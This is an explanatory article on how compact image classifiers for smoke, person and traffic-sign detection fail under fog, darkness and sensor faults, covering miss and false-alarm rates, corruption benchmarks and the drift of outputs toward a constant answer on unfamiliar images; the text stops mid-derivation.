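# How compact image classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs in safety-critical use

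## Compact classifiers, distribution shift and the two kinds of error

A compact image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a handful of classes and is small enough to run on the device that takes them. Watching a forest for smoke is a typical use. PyroNear, a wildfire-detection project in Paris that relies on volunteers, has stations on 12 lookout towers in France and Spain, with 38 cameras in total. Each station consists of cameras, a Raspberry Pi (a computer the size of a bank card) and a 4G USB key. In *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) chose a small network to find smoke in such images because the task calls for frugal computing. The camera in *HyperCam* (2025) is smaller still. It runs on one lithium battery and sleeps until motion or a button press wakes it, then takes a picture, classifies it on its own chip,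 sends the result to a phone and goes back to sleep.

A device that runs a compact classifier spares people from looking at every picture, so they depend on its output. In fog, at dusk or with a failing sensor, it may miss a plume and give the same output as when there is none.

### From an image to an alarm

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel and colour channel. In convolution, a small filter, often three pixels wide, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum of the numbers it covers at each position. Each layer applies many filters, producing new grids, also called channels, which the next layer filters. Near the end, the network averages each channel into a single number, and the last layers combine these numbers into one score per class. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WISE*, built a network of this kind to sort satellite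 images into three classes, "clear", "other" and "smoke". Its best version has only 0.12 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, its softmax probability is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 1.0 for "clear", 0.5 for "other" and 3.0 for "smoke" give probabilities of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. Only the differences between the scores matter, and the total is always 1, whatever the picture. A black frame from a dead camera gets its three probabilities as well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, count excessive confidence in wrong predictions among the common weaknesses of deep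 networks, so a softmax value of 0.82 need not mean that the answer is right 82 times in 100. To get an alarm from a classifier, an engineer sets a threshold $t$, and the device raises the alarm when the probability of "smoke" reaches it.

An object detector has a different output: a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Much of the best evidence on fire and smoke comes from small detectors, and an alarm system has to reduce their boxes to one decision per image. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, compared three rules for doing so on two public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, with 4,306 test images from D-Fire, a dataset of fires, smoke and scenes that resemble them. The simplest rule takes the highest confidence among the boxes as the score of the image. The "noisy-OR" rule lets weak boxes add up: with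 $c_1, c_2, c_3$ the three highest confidences, the score is

$$s = 1 - (1-c_1)(1-c_2)(1-c_3)$$

Three boxes with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.4 under the maximum rule and 0.66 under noisy-OR, so at a threshold of 0.5 they raise an alarm only under noisy-OR. The third rule takes the maximum but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image, on the assumption that they are often noise. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, that area is about 20 pixels square, and a distant fire can be that small.

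Many detection errors don't matter once the output is reduced to one decision. On the usual box-level measure, mean average precision, the two detectors reached only 0.746 and 0.771 out of 1. Yet under all three rules, an image with fire or smoke scored higher than an image without either in at least 99% of random pairs. A slightly misplaced box, or a second flame missed beside the first, lowers mean average precision but makes no difference to an alarm.

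### What makes a network compact

Most of the saving in a compact network comes from a cheaper form of convolution. Take a layer with $M$ input channels, $N$ output channels and filters $k$ pixels wide. An ordinary filter spans all input channels at once, so each output value costs $k^2M$ multiplications, and the $N$ values at one position cost $k^2MN$. Depthwise separable convolution splits this work in two. The depthwise step gives each input channel a single $k \times k$ filter of its own, at $k^2M$ multiplications per position. The pointwise step then mixes the channels with filters one pixel wide, at $MN$ multiplications. The cost relative to ordinary convolution is

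$$\frac{k^2M + MN}{k^2MN} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{k^2}$$

For $N = 128$ and $k = 3$ this comes to 0.008 + 0.111, or about 0.119, so an ordinary layer needs about 8.4 times as many multiplications as this one. Storage shrinks in the same proportion. With 128 input channels, the layer has 17,536 weights instead of 147,456. MobileNet, a family of networks for phones and smaller devices, is built on this operation, as is WISE.

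Designers can also make every layer narrower. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) uses a MobileNet at a quarter of its standard width as its reference model for detecting people. The model classifies a 96-by-96-pixel image as "person" or "no person" and occupies 325 KB. Because the number of multiplications in the pointwise step is proportional to $MN$, cutting both input and output channels to a quarter reduces that number to a sixteenth.

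Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, usually by dividing each by a scale factor and rounding to an integer. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory to a quarter. Quantization also suits small chips that work best with integers. Pruning removes weights or whole filters from a trained network. Sandireddy reports that the creators of D-Fire pruned the filters of a larger detector until it ran on a Raspberry Pi 4. A later section covers how each technique changes the errors on unfamiliar images.

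Hardware limits how large a compact classifier can be. A microcontroller (a complete computer on one chip, with very little memory) keeps the weights in flash storage and the intermediate grids in RAM. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, give about 128 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash as typical. The person-detection device in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (2026) has 256 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) uses a camera board that costs under $15 and has 512 KB of internal RAM, 8 MB of additional RAM and 8 MB of flash. *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection* (2026) ran its object detectors on the Raspberry Pi 4B and 5, single-board computers with gigabytes of RAM, thousands of times as much as a typical microcontroller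 has.

These budgets affect which hazards a device can find. A colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, the input size of the two fire detectors, takes 1.2 MB at one byte per value. That is nearly ten times the typical microcontroller's RAM, before the first layer has run. A picture of 96 by 96 pixels takes 28 KB and fits. But the average smoke box in PyroNear's image dataset covers only about 1% of the picture, which is a patch about 65 pixels square at the larger size and 10 pixels square at the smaller. *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring* (2024) also notes that detectors regularly need at least ten times as many parameters as simple classifiers, so it rules them out for its microcontroller cameras. Results from a detector on a Raspberry Pi therefore do not necessarily apply to a classifier on a microcontroller.

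### Images unlike the training data

A network learns from a particular set of images, called its training set. The dataset released with *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021), for example, contains nearly 25,000 smoke images from fixed cameras in Southern California. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image unlike those in the training set.

Lostanlen and colleagues trained the same small YOLOv8 detector on each of six smoke datasets and tested every version on all six. The version trained on a dataset named Nemo found 86.0% of the smoke in Nemo's own test images but only 13.9% in those of another dataset, Fuego, which is too little to be of much use in watching for fires. Its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, changed little, from 0.876 on Nemo to 0.840 on Fuego, so almost all of the loss was missed smoke. Part of the cause is probably the difference in scale, since smoke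 boxes cover 7.3% of the picture on average in Nemo, which includes frames from zoomed-in cameras, and less than 0.2% in Fuego. The drop is probably exaggerated, because Nemo's training and test images share some fires, which inflates the 86.0% figure.

Researchers distinguish two ways images can differ from the training set. In a covariate shift, the images look different but the correct labels stay the same. Dario and colleagues give weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as causes. If fog settles on a hillside where a fire is smouldering, the correct label is still "smoke", even though a training set of clear days contains no similar images. *Exploring State-of-the-art models for Early Detection of Forest Fires* (2025) lists the difficulty of telling smoke from cloud and fog among the main problems of the task, along with small distant plumes and smoke at night. In a semantic shift,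 the content changes, either because an object belongs to no class in the training set or because a known object takes a form the set did not contain. A vehicle's obstacle classifier trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians encounters a semantic shift when a fallen tree lies across the road.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a different sort of boundary because people set it, by stating the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as places, times of day and weather. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine-learning components in aircraft. PyroNear's researchers in effect set such a boundary when they filtered out night-time pictures as irrelevant to their application. *ForestProtector* (2025) handles the same limit by switching methods. Its forest camera system uses a neural network to detect smoke by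 day and a separate algorithm, based on brightness, colour and motion, to detect flames at night.

A designer who declares "daylight, all weathers" has included fog in the ODD, but if nobody collected foggy pictures for training, fog is still out-of-distribution (OOD) for the network. The system's documents then permit its use in conditions that its training left out. Dario and colleagues point out that a network may also answer correctly on some OOD images and fail on some in-distribution ones, which complicates runtime monitoring, where separate checks accept or reject inputs during operation.

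### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

An alarm can be wrong in two ways. Let $P$ be the set of test images that show a hazard, $N$ the set of those that do not, and $s(I)$ the alarm score of image $I$. At a threshold $t$,

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{|\{I \in P : s(I) < t\}|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{|\{I \in N : s(I) \geq t\}|}{|N|}$$

The miss rate is the share of hazard images that trigger no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless images that trigger one. Lowering the threshold can reduce misses but not increase them, and can add false alarms but not remove them. Bad weather can raise both rates. The worst errors that Sandireddy found for YOLOv8n included a false alarm on a forest in fog and a missed plume in haze.

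Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts misses and false alarms equally, which hides the misses, the more serious error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images, or 5%, show a hazard. A model that always answers "no hazard" is right on the other 950, so its accuracy is 95% even though it misses every hazard. A more useful model might miss 10% of the hazards and raise false alarms on 6% of the harmless images. It would make 5 + 57 = 62 errors, so its accuracy would be 93.8%, lower than that of the model that never raises an alarm.

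Accuracy can also mislead when most of the test images are positive. Smoke appears in 2,934 of the 3,292 pictures in PyroNear's image dataset, so a model that always answered "smoke" would be right on 89% of them. Smoke is much less common on real hillsides, so accuracy on such a dataset is a poor guide to how a camera will perform in service. The person classifier of Banbury and colleagues reaches about 86% accuracy, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many people it misses.

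Frequent false alarms give an operator a strong reason to raise the threshold and accept more misses. The American camera network from which PyroNear gathered images supplies one picture per camera per minute, or 1,440 a day. At a false alarm rate of 1%, each camera would produce about 14 false alarms a day.

### Silent failure and safe states

A false alarm is also easier to discover than a miss, because it prompts someone to look at the picture and find, for example, a cloud. A silent failure is a wrong output that nothing in the system flags, and a missed hazard is the most dangerous example. In Sandireddy's test of YOLOv8n, the four lowest-scoring hazard images all scored 0.00 because the detector drew no box on them, even with the confidence cut-off for reporting a box set at 0.001. Software that received this output could not have told those images from empty landscapes, and no threshold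 above zero could have recovered them. Silent failures can also start outside the network. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) warns that a model that needs more RAM than the chip has may fail without an error message.

Safety engineers classify systems by how they behave after a fault. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) bases its definitions on the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state, as when a driverless car pulls over and stops. A fail-operational system continues with at least its normal performance. Steering with two motors is fail-operational if either motor can do the whole job alone. A fail-degraded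 system continues safely but with reduced performance, as when a car drives home at reduced speed. Each label applies only to specified faults, so the same steering may keep working after losing one motor but not after losing both.

The definitions need care when the component is a classifier. Stolte and colleagues assume that the designers have specified the system adequately and taken its technical limits fully into account. A network that misclassifies fog while every part works as built breaks that assumption, and the car industry covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448. A safe state is also a property of the whole system. A drone may be able to land when its obstacle classifier becomes unreliable, but switching off a smoke camera does not stop a fire, so safety then depends on a ranger or a second camera covering the same slope.

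The related term "fail-silent" can cause confusion. Engineers use it for a component that stops producing output when it fails. Other parts of the system can detect the missing output and react, but a camera that keeps reporting "no smoke" from a burning hillside gives them no sign that it has failed.

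## How classifiers are tested under fog, darkness and sensor faults

To test a classifier in fog, testers need foggy pictures whose correct labels are known. They can add simulated fog to ordinary test pictures that are already labelled. If the classifier raises an alarm on the clear picture of a smoke plume but not on the foggy version, the added fog caused the miss. Testers can also film in real fog and label the frames by hand. This avoids simulation, but pictures from foggy and clear days usually differ in other ways too, such as the place, the distance to the hazard and the camera's settings, and any of these may explain a change in the results.

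In both cases the tester should set the network and its alarm threshold before the test and leave them unchanged. Choosing a new threshold for the foggy images would understate how much fog harms performance, because nobody resets the threshold on a camera in service each time the weather changes.

### Fog and distance

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of its path to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path. The usual model of this has two terms:

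$$I = J\,t + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, $I$ is the brightness the camera records, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. The symbol $d$ is the distance to the object, $\beta$ measures how strongly each metre of fog scatters light, and $t$ is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera.

If $\beta = 0.03$ per metre and a person stands 50 m away, then $t = e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. Assume that in clear air the person's coat has a brightness of 60 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the wall just behind has 100, and the fog has 200. In the fog, the coat comes out at 169 and the wall at 178. The fog adds the same amount of light to both but lets through only about 22% of the light from each, so the difference between them shrinks from 40 to 9. At 10 m, 74% of the contrast would remain. At 100 m, only 5% would remain,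 or two grey levels, and ordinary camera noise can hide a difference that small.

Much thinner fog is enough to impair a smoke camera. With $\beta = 0.001$ per metre, a person 50 m away keeps 95% of their contrast, but a plume 2 km away keeps only 14%. A result for "light fog" therefore means little unless the tester also gives the distance to the hazard.

The model requires a distance for every pixel in a photograph, which may come from a second camera, a laser scanner or a network that estimates depth. It also assumes evenly thick fog in daylight. At night, a car's headlights light up the fog directly ahead, so $A$ is no longer constant across the picture.

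In the example above, a person at 150 m in very dense fog keeps about 1% of the contrast. This is less than half a grey level, and rounding can erase it. In that case, no classifier could find the person in the picture. Someone comparing two networks may reasonably leave such pictures out, but anyone judging an alarm system should count them as misses, since the person is still in the road.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

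Simulated tests are usually modelled on ImageNet-C, a dataset introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It contains the validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object, corrupted in 15 ways at five severities each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects. For example, impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture, as bit errors can, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens.

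Networks should not be trained on the corruptions used to test them, such as snow, because this would make them look more robust than they are. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, including one that imitates rain or mud on the lens.

To score a network $f$ on corruption $c$, the tester measures its error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ at each severity $s$, adds up the five values and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

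$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, usually given as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes the score a comparison with AlexNet rather than an error rate. ResNet-50, a widely used full-sized network, scores 66% on fog, which means its error rate there is about two thirds of AlexNet's.

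A network can also get a good mCE because it is more accurate overall. ResNet-50, which has an mCE of 76.7%, gets 23.9% of clean pictures wrong, while AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong. The relative mCE subtracts each network's error on clean pictures, so it compares only the errors that the damage adds. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's.

Averaging hides differences between corruptions. SqueezeNet, a compact network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean pictures, has an mCE of 104.4%, but it scores 97% on fog and 134% on JPEG compression. That difference matters if a device compresses its pictures before classifying them. Adding up error rates across severities also hides how performance changes as conditions worsen. A network with an error rate of 20% at every severity gets the same score as one with 10% at the first four and 60% at the fifth, though only the second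 misclassifies most pictures in the densest fog. The test has 1,000 classes and counts every wrong answer alike, so it gives no separate figure for missed hazards.

ImageNet-C simulates fog by overlaying a different random, cloud-like pattern on each picture, generated with the diamond-square algorithm. The method does not account for distance, so a face close to the camera is obscured as much as a hill on the horizon, whereas real fog would hide the hill and leave the face almost untouched. The test shows how a network responds to pale, patchy pictures, but it is a poor guide to whether a classifier will stop detecting a distant plume before a near one.

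None of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions simulates night. The brightness corruption represents changes in daylight. The researchers link one of their noise corruptions to low light, but they add that noise to photographs with ordinary exposure, so it doesn't reproduce a dark scene.

### Why a dimmed photograph is not a night photograph

A camera pixel in effect counts photons, and photons arrive at random. If a pixel receives $N$ photons on average, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons the variation is about 100, or 1% of the signal, and with 100 photons it is about 10, or 10%. The camera's electronics also add noise, which is larger relative to the signal when there is little light.

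Software that dims a daylight photograph to a hundredth of its brightness reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the noise stays at about 1% of the signal. The resulting image is dark but clean, with fainter edges in the same places.

At night, a camera also exposes for longer, which blurs anything that moves, and amplifies the signal, which makes noise visible. Its software may then remove fine texture along with the noise, and thin smoke is mostly fine texture. Headlights and street lamps overload some pixels while their surroundings stay black. With these changes, a night picture can have the same average brightness as one taken in the afternoon.

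A study of bird recognition for airports shows that a dimming test can reassure too easily. In *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026) trained separate classifiers to name the species of large, medium and small birds in flight. All three use ResNet50V2, a network far too large for a microcontroller, on pictures 512 pixels square. The test sets held 252, 240 and 140 pictures. The researchers simulated rain by blending slanted grey streaks into the pictures, snow by adding blurred white spots, a poor sensor by adding random noise to every pixel, and darkness by multiplying all pixel values by a number below one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, at the strongest level of each effect.

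| Condition | Large birds | Medium birds | Small birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 97.6 | 96.3 | 92.9 |
| Rain, 50% intensity | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| Snow, 50% intensity | 46.8 | 31.7 | 50.7 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| Brightness reduced to 30% | above 96 | 94.2 | 88.6 |

In light rain (5% intensity), all three classifiers stayed within a percentage point of their original accuracy. However, the rows for rain and noise are identical to the second decimal place in the original figures. One set was probably copied over the other by mistake, so I would not rely on either. Heavy snow reduced accuracy the most. The medium-bird classifier did worst in it, which Sabziyan Varnousfaderani and colleagues attribute to flakes covering parts of the bird, but that classifier also had to choose among ten species, while the other two had only seven.

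When pictures were dimmed to 30% brightness, the medium-bird classifier classified only five fewer of the 240 pictures correctly. The researchers conclude that their networks are highly resilient to mild and moderate loss of brightness, which is fair for dimmed daylight pictures. They also meant the test to represent evening light, but it can't, because evening pictures are both dark and noisy, and the researchers tested darkness and noise separately. The experiment also doesn't measure how often birds are missed, because its classifiers only choose between species, and the researchers didn't run the weather tests on the network that separates birds from aircraft.

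A better way to test a classifier in darkness is to photograph the same scene with the device's own camera at a series of measured light levels, with automatic exposure switched on. Each dark picture still has a matching bright one, and the noise, blur and processing are real. This works well for a person in a corridor but is much harder for smoke on a hillside, where the tester cannot control the light.

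Outsiders can also test a finished product whose network they cannot inspect. In tests of automatic braking, a pedestrian dummy crosses a track in front of a car, by day and again at night, and the testers record whether the car stops in time. This tests the sensors, network, threshold and brakes together, so it comes closest to measuring the risk to a pedestrian. If the car hits the dummy, however, the collision alone does not show which part failed.

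### Traffic signs on dark roads

Recorded video avoids the problems of simulation but gives researchers less control. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a traffic-sign reader on a Jetson Orin Nano, a $399 embedded computer with 8 GB of memory. A small detector, YOLOv8s, finds signs in the frame without naming them, and a full-sized classifier, ResNet-50, then gives each sign one of 41 labels. The researchers ran the system on four videos from Indian roads and labelled all 50,732 frames by hand.

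In the table, sign size is the side length of a square with the same area as the average sign. Detection is mean average precision, the box-level measure from the previous section, shown here as a percentage. Precision and recall are averages over the types of sign, and a sign counts towards recall only if the system both finds it and labels it correctly.

| Video | Sign size (pixels) | Detection (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
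|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense city traffic | 115 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 72.1 |
| Rain | 115 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| Unlit rural road | 68 | 56.6 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Unfamiliar signs | 74 | 59.4 | 24.0 | 28.3 |

On the unlit road, detection fell by 16.5 points and precision by 7. Mishra and colleagues infer that the detector is the less reliable stage in the dark, because it misses many signs while the classifier usually reads the detected ones correctly. In a hazard alarm, a missed detection would be the more dangerous failure, since the second-stage classifier never receives what the detector misses.

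It is unclear how much of this loss is due to darkness, because the signs on the rural road were also much smaller in the picture than those in the city. Detection was almost as poor in the video of unfamiliar signs, which were nearly as small, so size may account for a good part of the loss. Sign size does not affect the comparison between the city and rain videos, where the signs were equally large. Detection was 12 points lower in the rain. The city video was also filmed at night, under street lamps, and the training pictures came from night drives. The experiment therefore compares a lit night with an unlit one and has no daytime result.

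Mean average precision cannot be converted into a miss rate. The researchers also left out signs below a minimum visibility, to avoid penalising the detector for missing signs that nobody could make out. That is sensible for judging a detector, but it makes the figures too optimistic as an estimate of how many signs a driver-assistance system would miss.

Signs of unfamiliar design or type are a semantic shift, and here the classifier was the weaker part of the system, with its precision falling to 24%. It handled some cases well, labelling one board of an unknown type "unknown" with 91% confidence. It labelled two other unfamiliar direction signs "direction" with 50% and 52% confidence, so a confidence threshold could have caught them. Its worst error was to label a decorative roadside board, which was not a traffic sign, "direction" with 89% confidence. The system also smooths its answers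 over time. Once a label has appeared in three of the last five readings of an object, with an average confidence above 60%, the system keeps it until strong evidence for another label builds up. This smoothing raised accuracy by 10.6 points in the city video, but it would also keep a confident mistake like the label on the decorative board.

When Mishra and colleagues moved three existing sign-recognition models from the sign dataset's still pictures to continuous video, the models' mean average precision fell by 20 to 30 points. One of them, YOLO-LLTS, is designed for low light, and it fell from 90.0% to 60.5%. The still pictures come from the same recordings as three of the videos, but the dataset's curators had discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur. Cleaning a test set this way removes many of the frames on which a model is likely to miss a hazard.

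The team also tested the system on a 55-minute, 26 km drive. It processed 16 frames per second on the road and 32 in the laboratory, so laboratory tests can show twice the speed the system reaches in a vehicle. The team measured speed and temperature during the drive, but not accuracy. In the laboratory runs, the system was fastest on the unlit road, at 42 frames per second. Classifying each sign it finds takes about 20 milliseconds, so the system runs faster when there are fewer signs or when it misses some. A high frame rate is therefore not evidence that the system is detecting signs well.

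### Person detection by light and distance

Both of these studies used full-sized classifiers. For networks that fit on a microcontroller, the most useful evidence comes from Wake Vision, a dataset of almost 6 million pictures, some with people and some without. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) sorted its test pictures into groups and scored classifiers on each group separately. A picture counts as dark if its average grey value is below 85 out of 255, and as bright if it is above 170. A person counts as near if the box around them covers more than 60% of the picture, and as far if it covers less than 10%.

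The researchers trained the same compact classifier, a MobileNetV2 at a quarter of its standard width, on Wake Vision and on an older dataset, Visual Wake Words. They give the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, the share of people found, into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The networks trained on Wake Vision scored 0.85 on dark pictures and 0.82 on bright ones, while those trained on the older dataset scored 0.81 and 0.82. Darkness in this sense was therefore not a major problem. Distance was a bigger problem for the Wake Vision networks, which scored 0.91 on near people and 0.59 on far ones.

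The network trained on the older dataset, Visual Wake Words, did better at long range, with 0.67, probably because that dataset counts smaller figures. Visual Wake Words leaves out only people who cover less than 0.5% of the picture, while Wake Vision by default leaves out those who cover less than 5%. Over the whole test set, the network trained on Wake Vision was more accurate by one to two percentage points. A designer who went by overall accuracy alone would therefore pick the worse network for a camera that has to spot people far away.

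The lighting groups contain real photographs with real noise, but they are sorted by average brightness, which is measured from the stored picture rather than the scene. A photograph taken at noon can count as dark if a black coat fills the frame, and a street at night can count as normal if the camera has brightened it enough. Banbury and colleagues also note that pictures from the internet tend to be well lit and well framed, unlike the views of a fixed camera on a wall. A score of 0.85 on the dark group is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would work in a car park at midnight.

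F1 also doesn't distinguish missed people from false alarms, a difference that matters to someone installing an alarm. A network with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.43 scores 0.59 and misses 57% of people. A network with a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.95 gets the same score, but it misses only 5% of people and raises many false alarms.

### Failing sensors and sequences of pictures

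Some sensor faults can be tested in the same way as weather. A tester can add noise, blur the picture, black out a column of pixels or paste in droplets, then raise the severity step by step. Real droplets can distort objects as well as hide them. In the rain video from India, water on the lens spread a car's brake light into a large red disc, which the detector reported as a sign and the classifier labelled "unknown".

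A total sensor fault, such as a lens cap left on, leaves no information about the hazard in the picture, so a test cannot reasonably require the right class. The tester can instead check whether anything in the system reports the fault. A frozen camera is harder to catch because it keeps delivering the last good frame. Each copy looks normal by itself, so a test that scores pictures one at a time will miss the fault. Only a test on sequences can reveal it, for instance by starting a fire after the picture has frozen.

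Testing on sequences also reveals instability that cannot be seen in single pictures. Alongside ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which the picture changes only slightly from frame to frame. When the scale of the picture changed gradually, the network ResNet-18 switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Such switches could cause an alarm that needs several positive frames in a row to miss a hazard, even if most frames were classified correctly.

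### What a useful report contains

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures with a hazard and 900 without. In clear weather, a classifier misses 10 hazards and raises 54 false alarms. In fog, it misses 55 hazards and raises 9 false alarms. It makes 64 errors in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 93.6%, but its miss rate rises from 10% to 55%.

A useful report therefore gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately for each condition and severity, at a threshold fixed in advance. It should state severity in units that people on site can measure, such as visibility in metres or light in lux, because they can't compare a program setting such as "50% snow" with the actual weather. Hazards should be grouped by distance or by size in the image, since fog and low resolution both affect distant hazards most. If the images are simulated, the report should describe how, and if the tester left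 out frames as unusable, it should say how many and why. An overall figure for a particular site also requires knowing how often each condition occurs there, which a later section covers.

The report should also give the number of pictures used to calculate each rate, because splitting a test set by weather, severity and distance soon leaves small groups. In a group of 20 hazard pictures, one more miss raises the miss rate by five percentage points.

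## Which answer a network gives when the image carries little information

When fog hides most of a scene, a classifier may miss a fire or raise a false alarm. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images become less familiar, the outputs of many networks drift toward one fixed answer. This is roughly the answer that would have done best in training if the network had to answer without seeing the images. For a network trained on few images of hazards, that answer is "no hazard", so it is more likely to miss the fire than to raise a false alarm.

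### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues call this answer the optimal constant solution (OCS). If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, then

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

The image does not appear in the formula, so the answer depends only on the labels and the loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Suppose a share $q$ of the training images show a hazard, and a network gives "hazard" the same probability $p$ every time. Its average loss is

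$$\ell(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With 5% hazards, the constant answer 0.05 has an average loss of 0.20, while an undecided 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. For a network that estimates a quantity and trains on squared error, the OCS is the average of the training values.

### The evidence for a drift

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar data. Seven of the eight datasets contain images, and the other contains product reviews. The unfamiliar images included corrupted versions of small photographs, sketches of everyday objects, blurred faces, and skin lesions from patients in another country.

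To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 means it always could. The networks' outputs were closer to the OCS on more unfamiliar test sets, and this held for three different loss functions.

A classifier might appear to drift toward the OCS simply because its scores shrink toward zero, which makes the softmax probabilities more even. To check this, Kang and colleagues also trained networks that output an estimate and its uncertainty. The OCS for these networks has a large uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty did grow as the images became noisier, which shrinking outputs cannot explain.

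All these results are averages over whole test sets, and comparing distances to the OCS is informative only if the test sets have similar class proportions. For the product reviews, the researchers kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. None of the tasks involved a hazard alarm. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on compact hazard classifiers in 2025 or 2026, though later work supports parts of the explanation.

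### How the signal fades

A typical layer multiplies its inputs, called features, by its weights, adds constants called biases, and sets negative results to zero using a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The biases are the same for every image, so all information about a particular image comes through the multiplication.

Training fits the weights to patterns in the training images. Features that don't match those patterns produce a weak response, even if they are as large as features that do. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 0 for its two features. A familiar image with feature values of 2 and 1 gives $3 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 = 6$. An unfamiliar image with values of 0.5 and 2.18, which have the same overall size, gives only 1.5. The next layer may weaken the signal further in the same way, while each layer still adds its biases at full strength.

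Kang and colleagues tested two small networks. One has four layers and reads handwritten digits. The other, ResNet20, has about 0.27 million parameters and sorts the small photographs of CIFAR10 into ten classes. As the researchers rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers. They then calculated what the networks would output if the features at a late layer were all zero, leaving only the biases. The result closely matched the optimal constant solution (OCS). The features of a larger network, ResNet-50, shrank similarly when it received sketches instead of photographs.

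*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) suggests why the biases come to hold this answer. Early in training, the biases push the network's output toward the average of the labels, including in convolutional networks. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) supports the other half of the mechanism. It describes a classifier trained with only two features so that they could be plotted directly. The features of unfamiliar images tended to lie closer to zero than those of familiar ones.

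Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis of an idealised network gives two reasons for caution with compact hazard classifiers. First, the shrinking becomes stronger in deeper and wider networks, so it may be weaker in compact ones, which are narrow. Second, the final bias depends only on the training images closest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the OCS if hazards are as common among these difficult images as in the whole training set. If half of the difficult images show hazards, the default answer will be nearer 0.5 than 0.05.

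### What a rare hazard does to the default

Kang and colleagues did not study rare hazards, so the calculations below apply their finding and are not results of theirs. They assume an ideal classifier whose default is exactly the OCS. The difference between its "hazard" and "no hazard" scores is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + e$$

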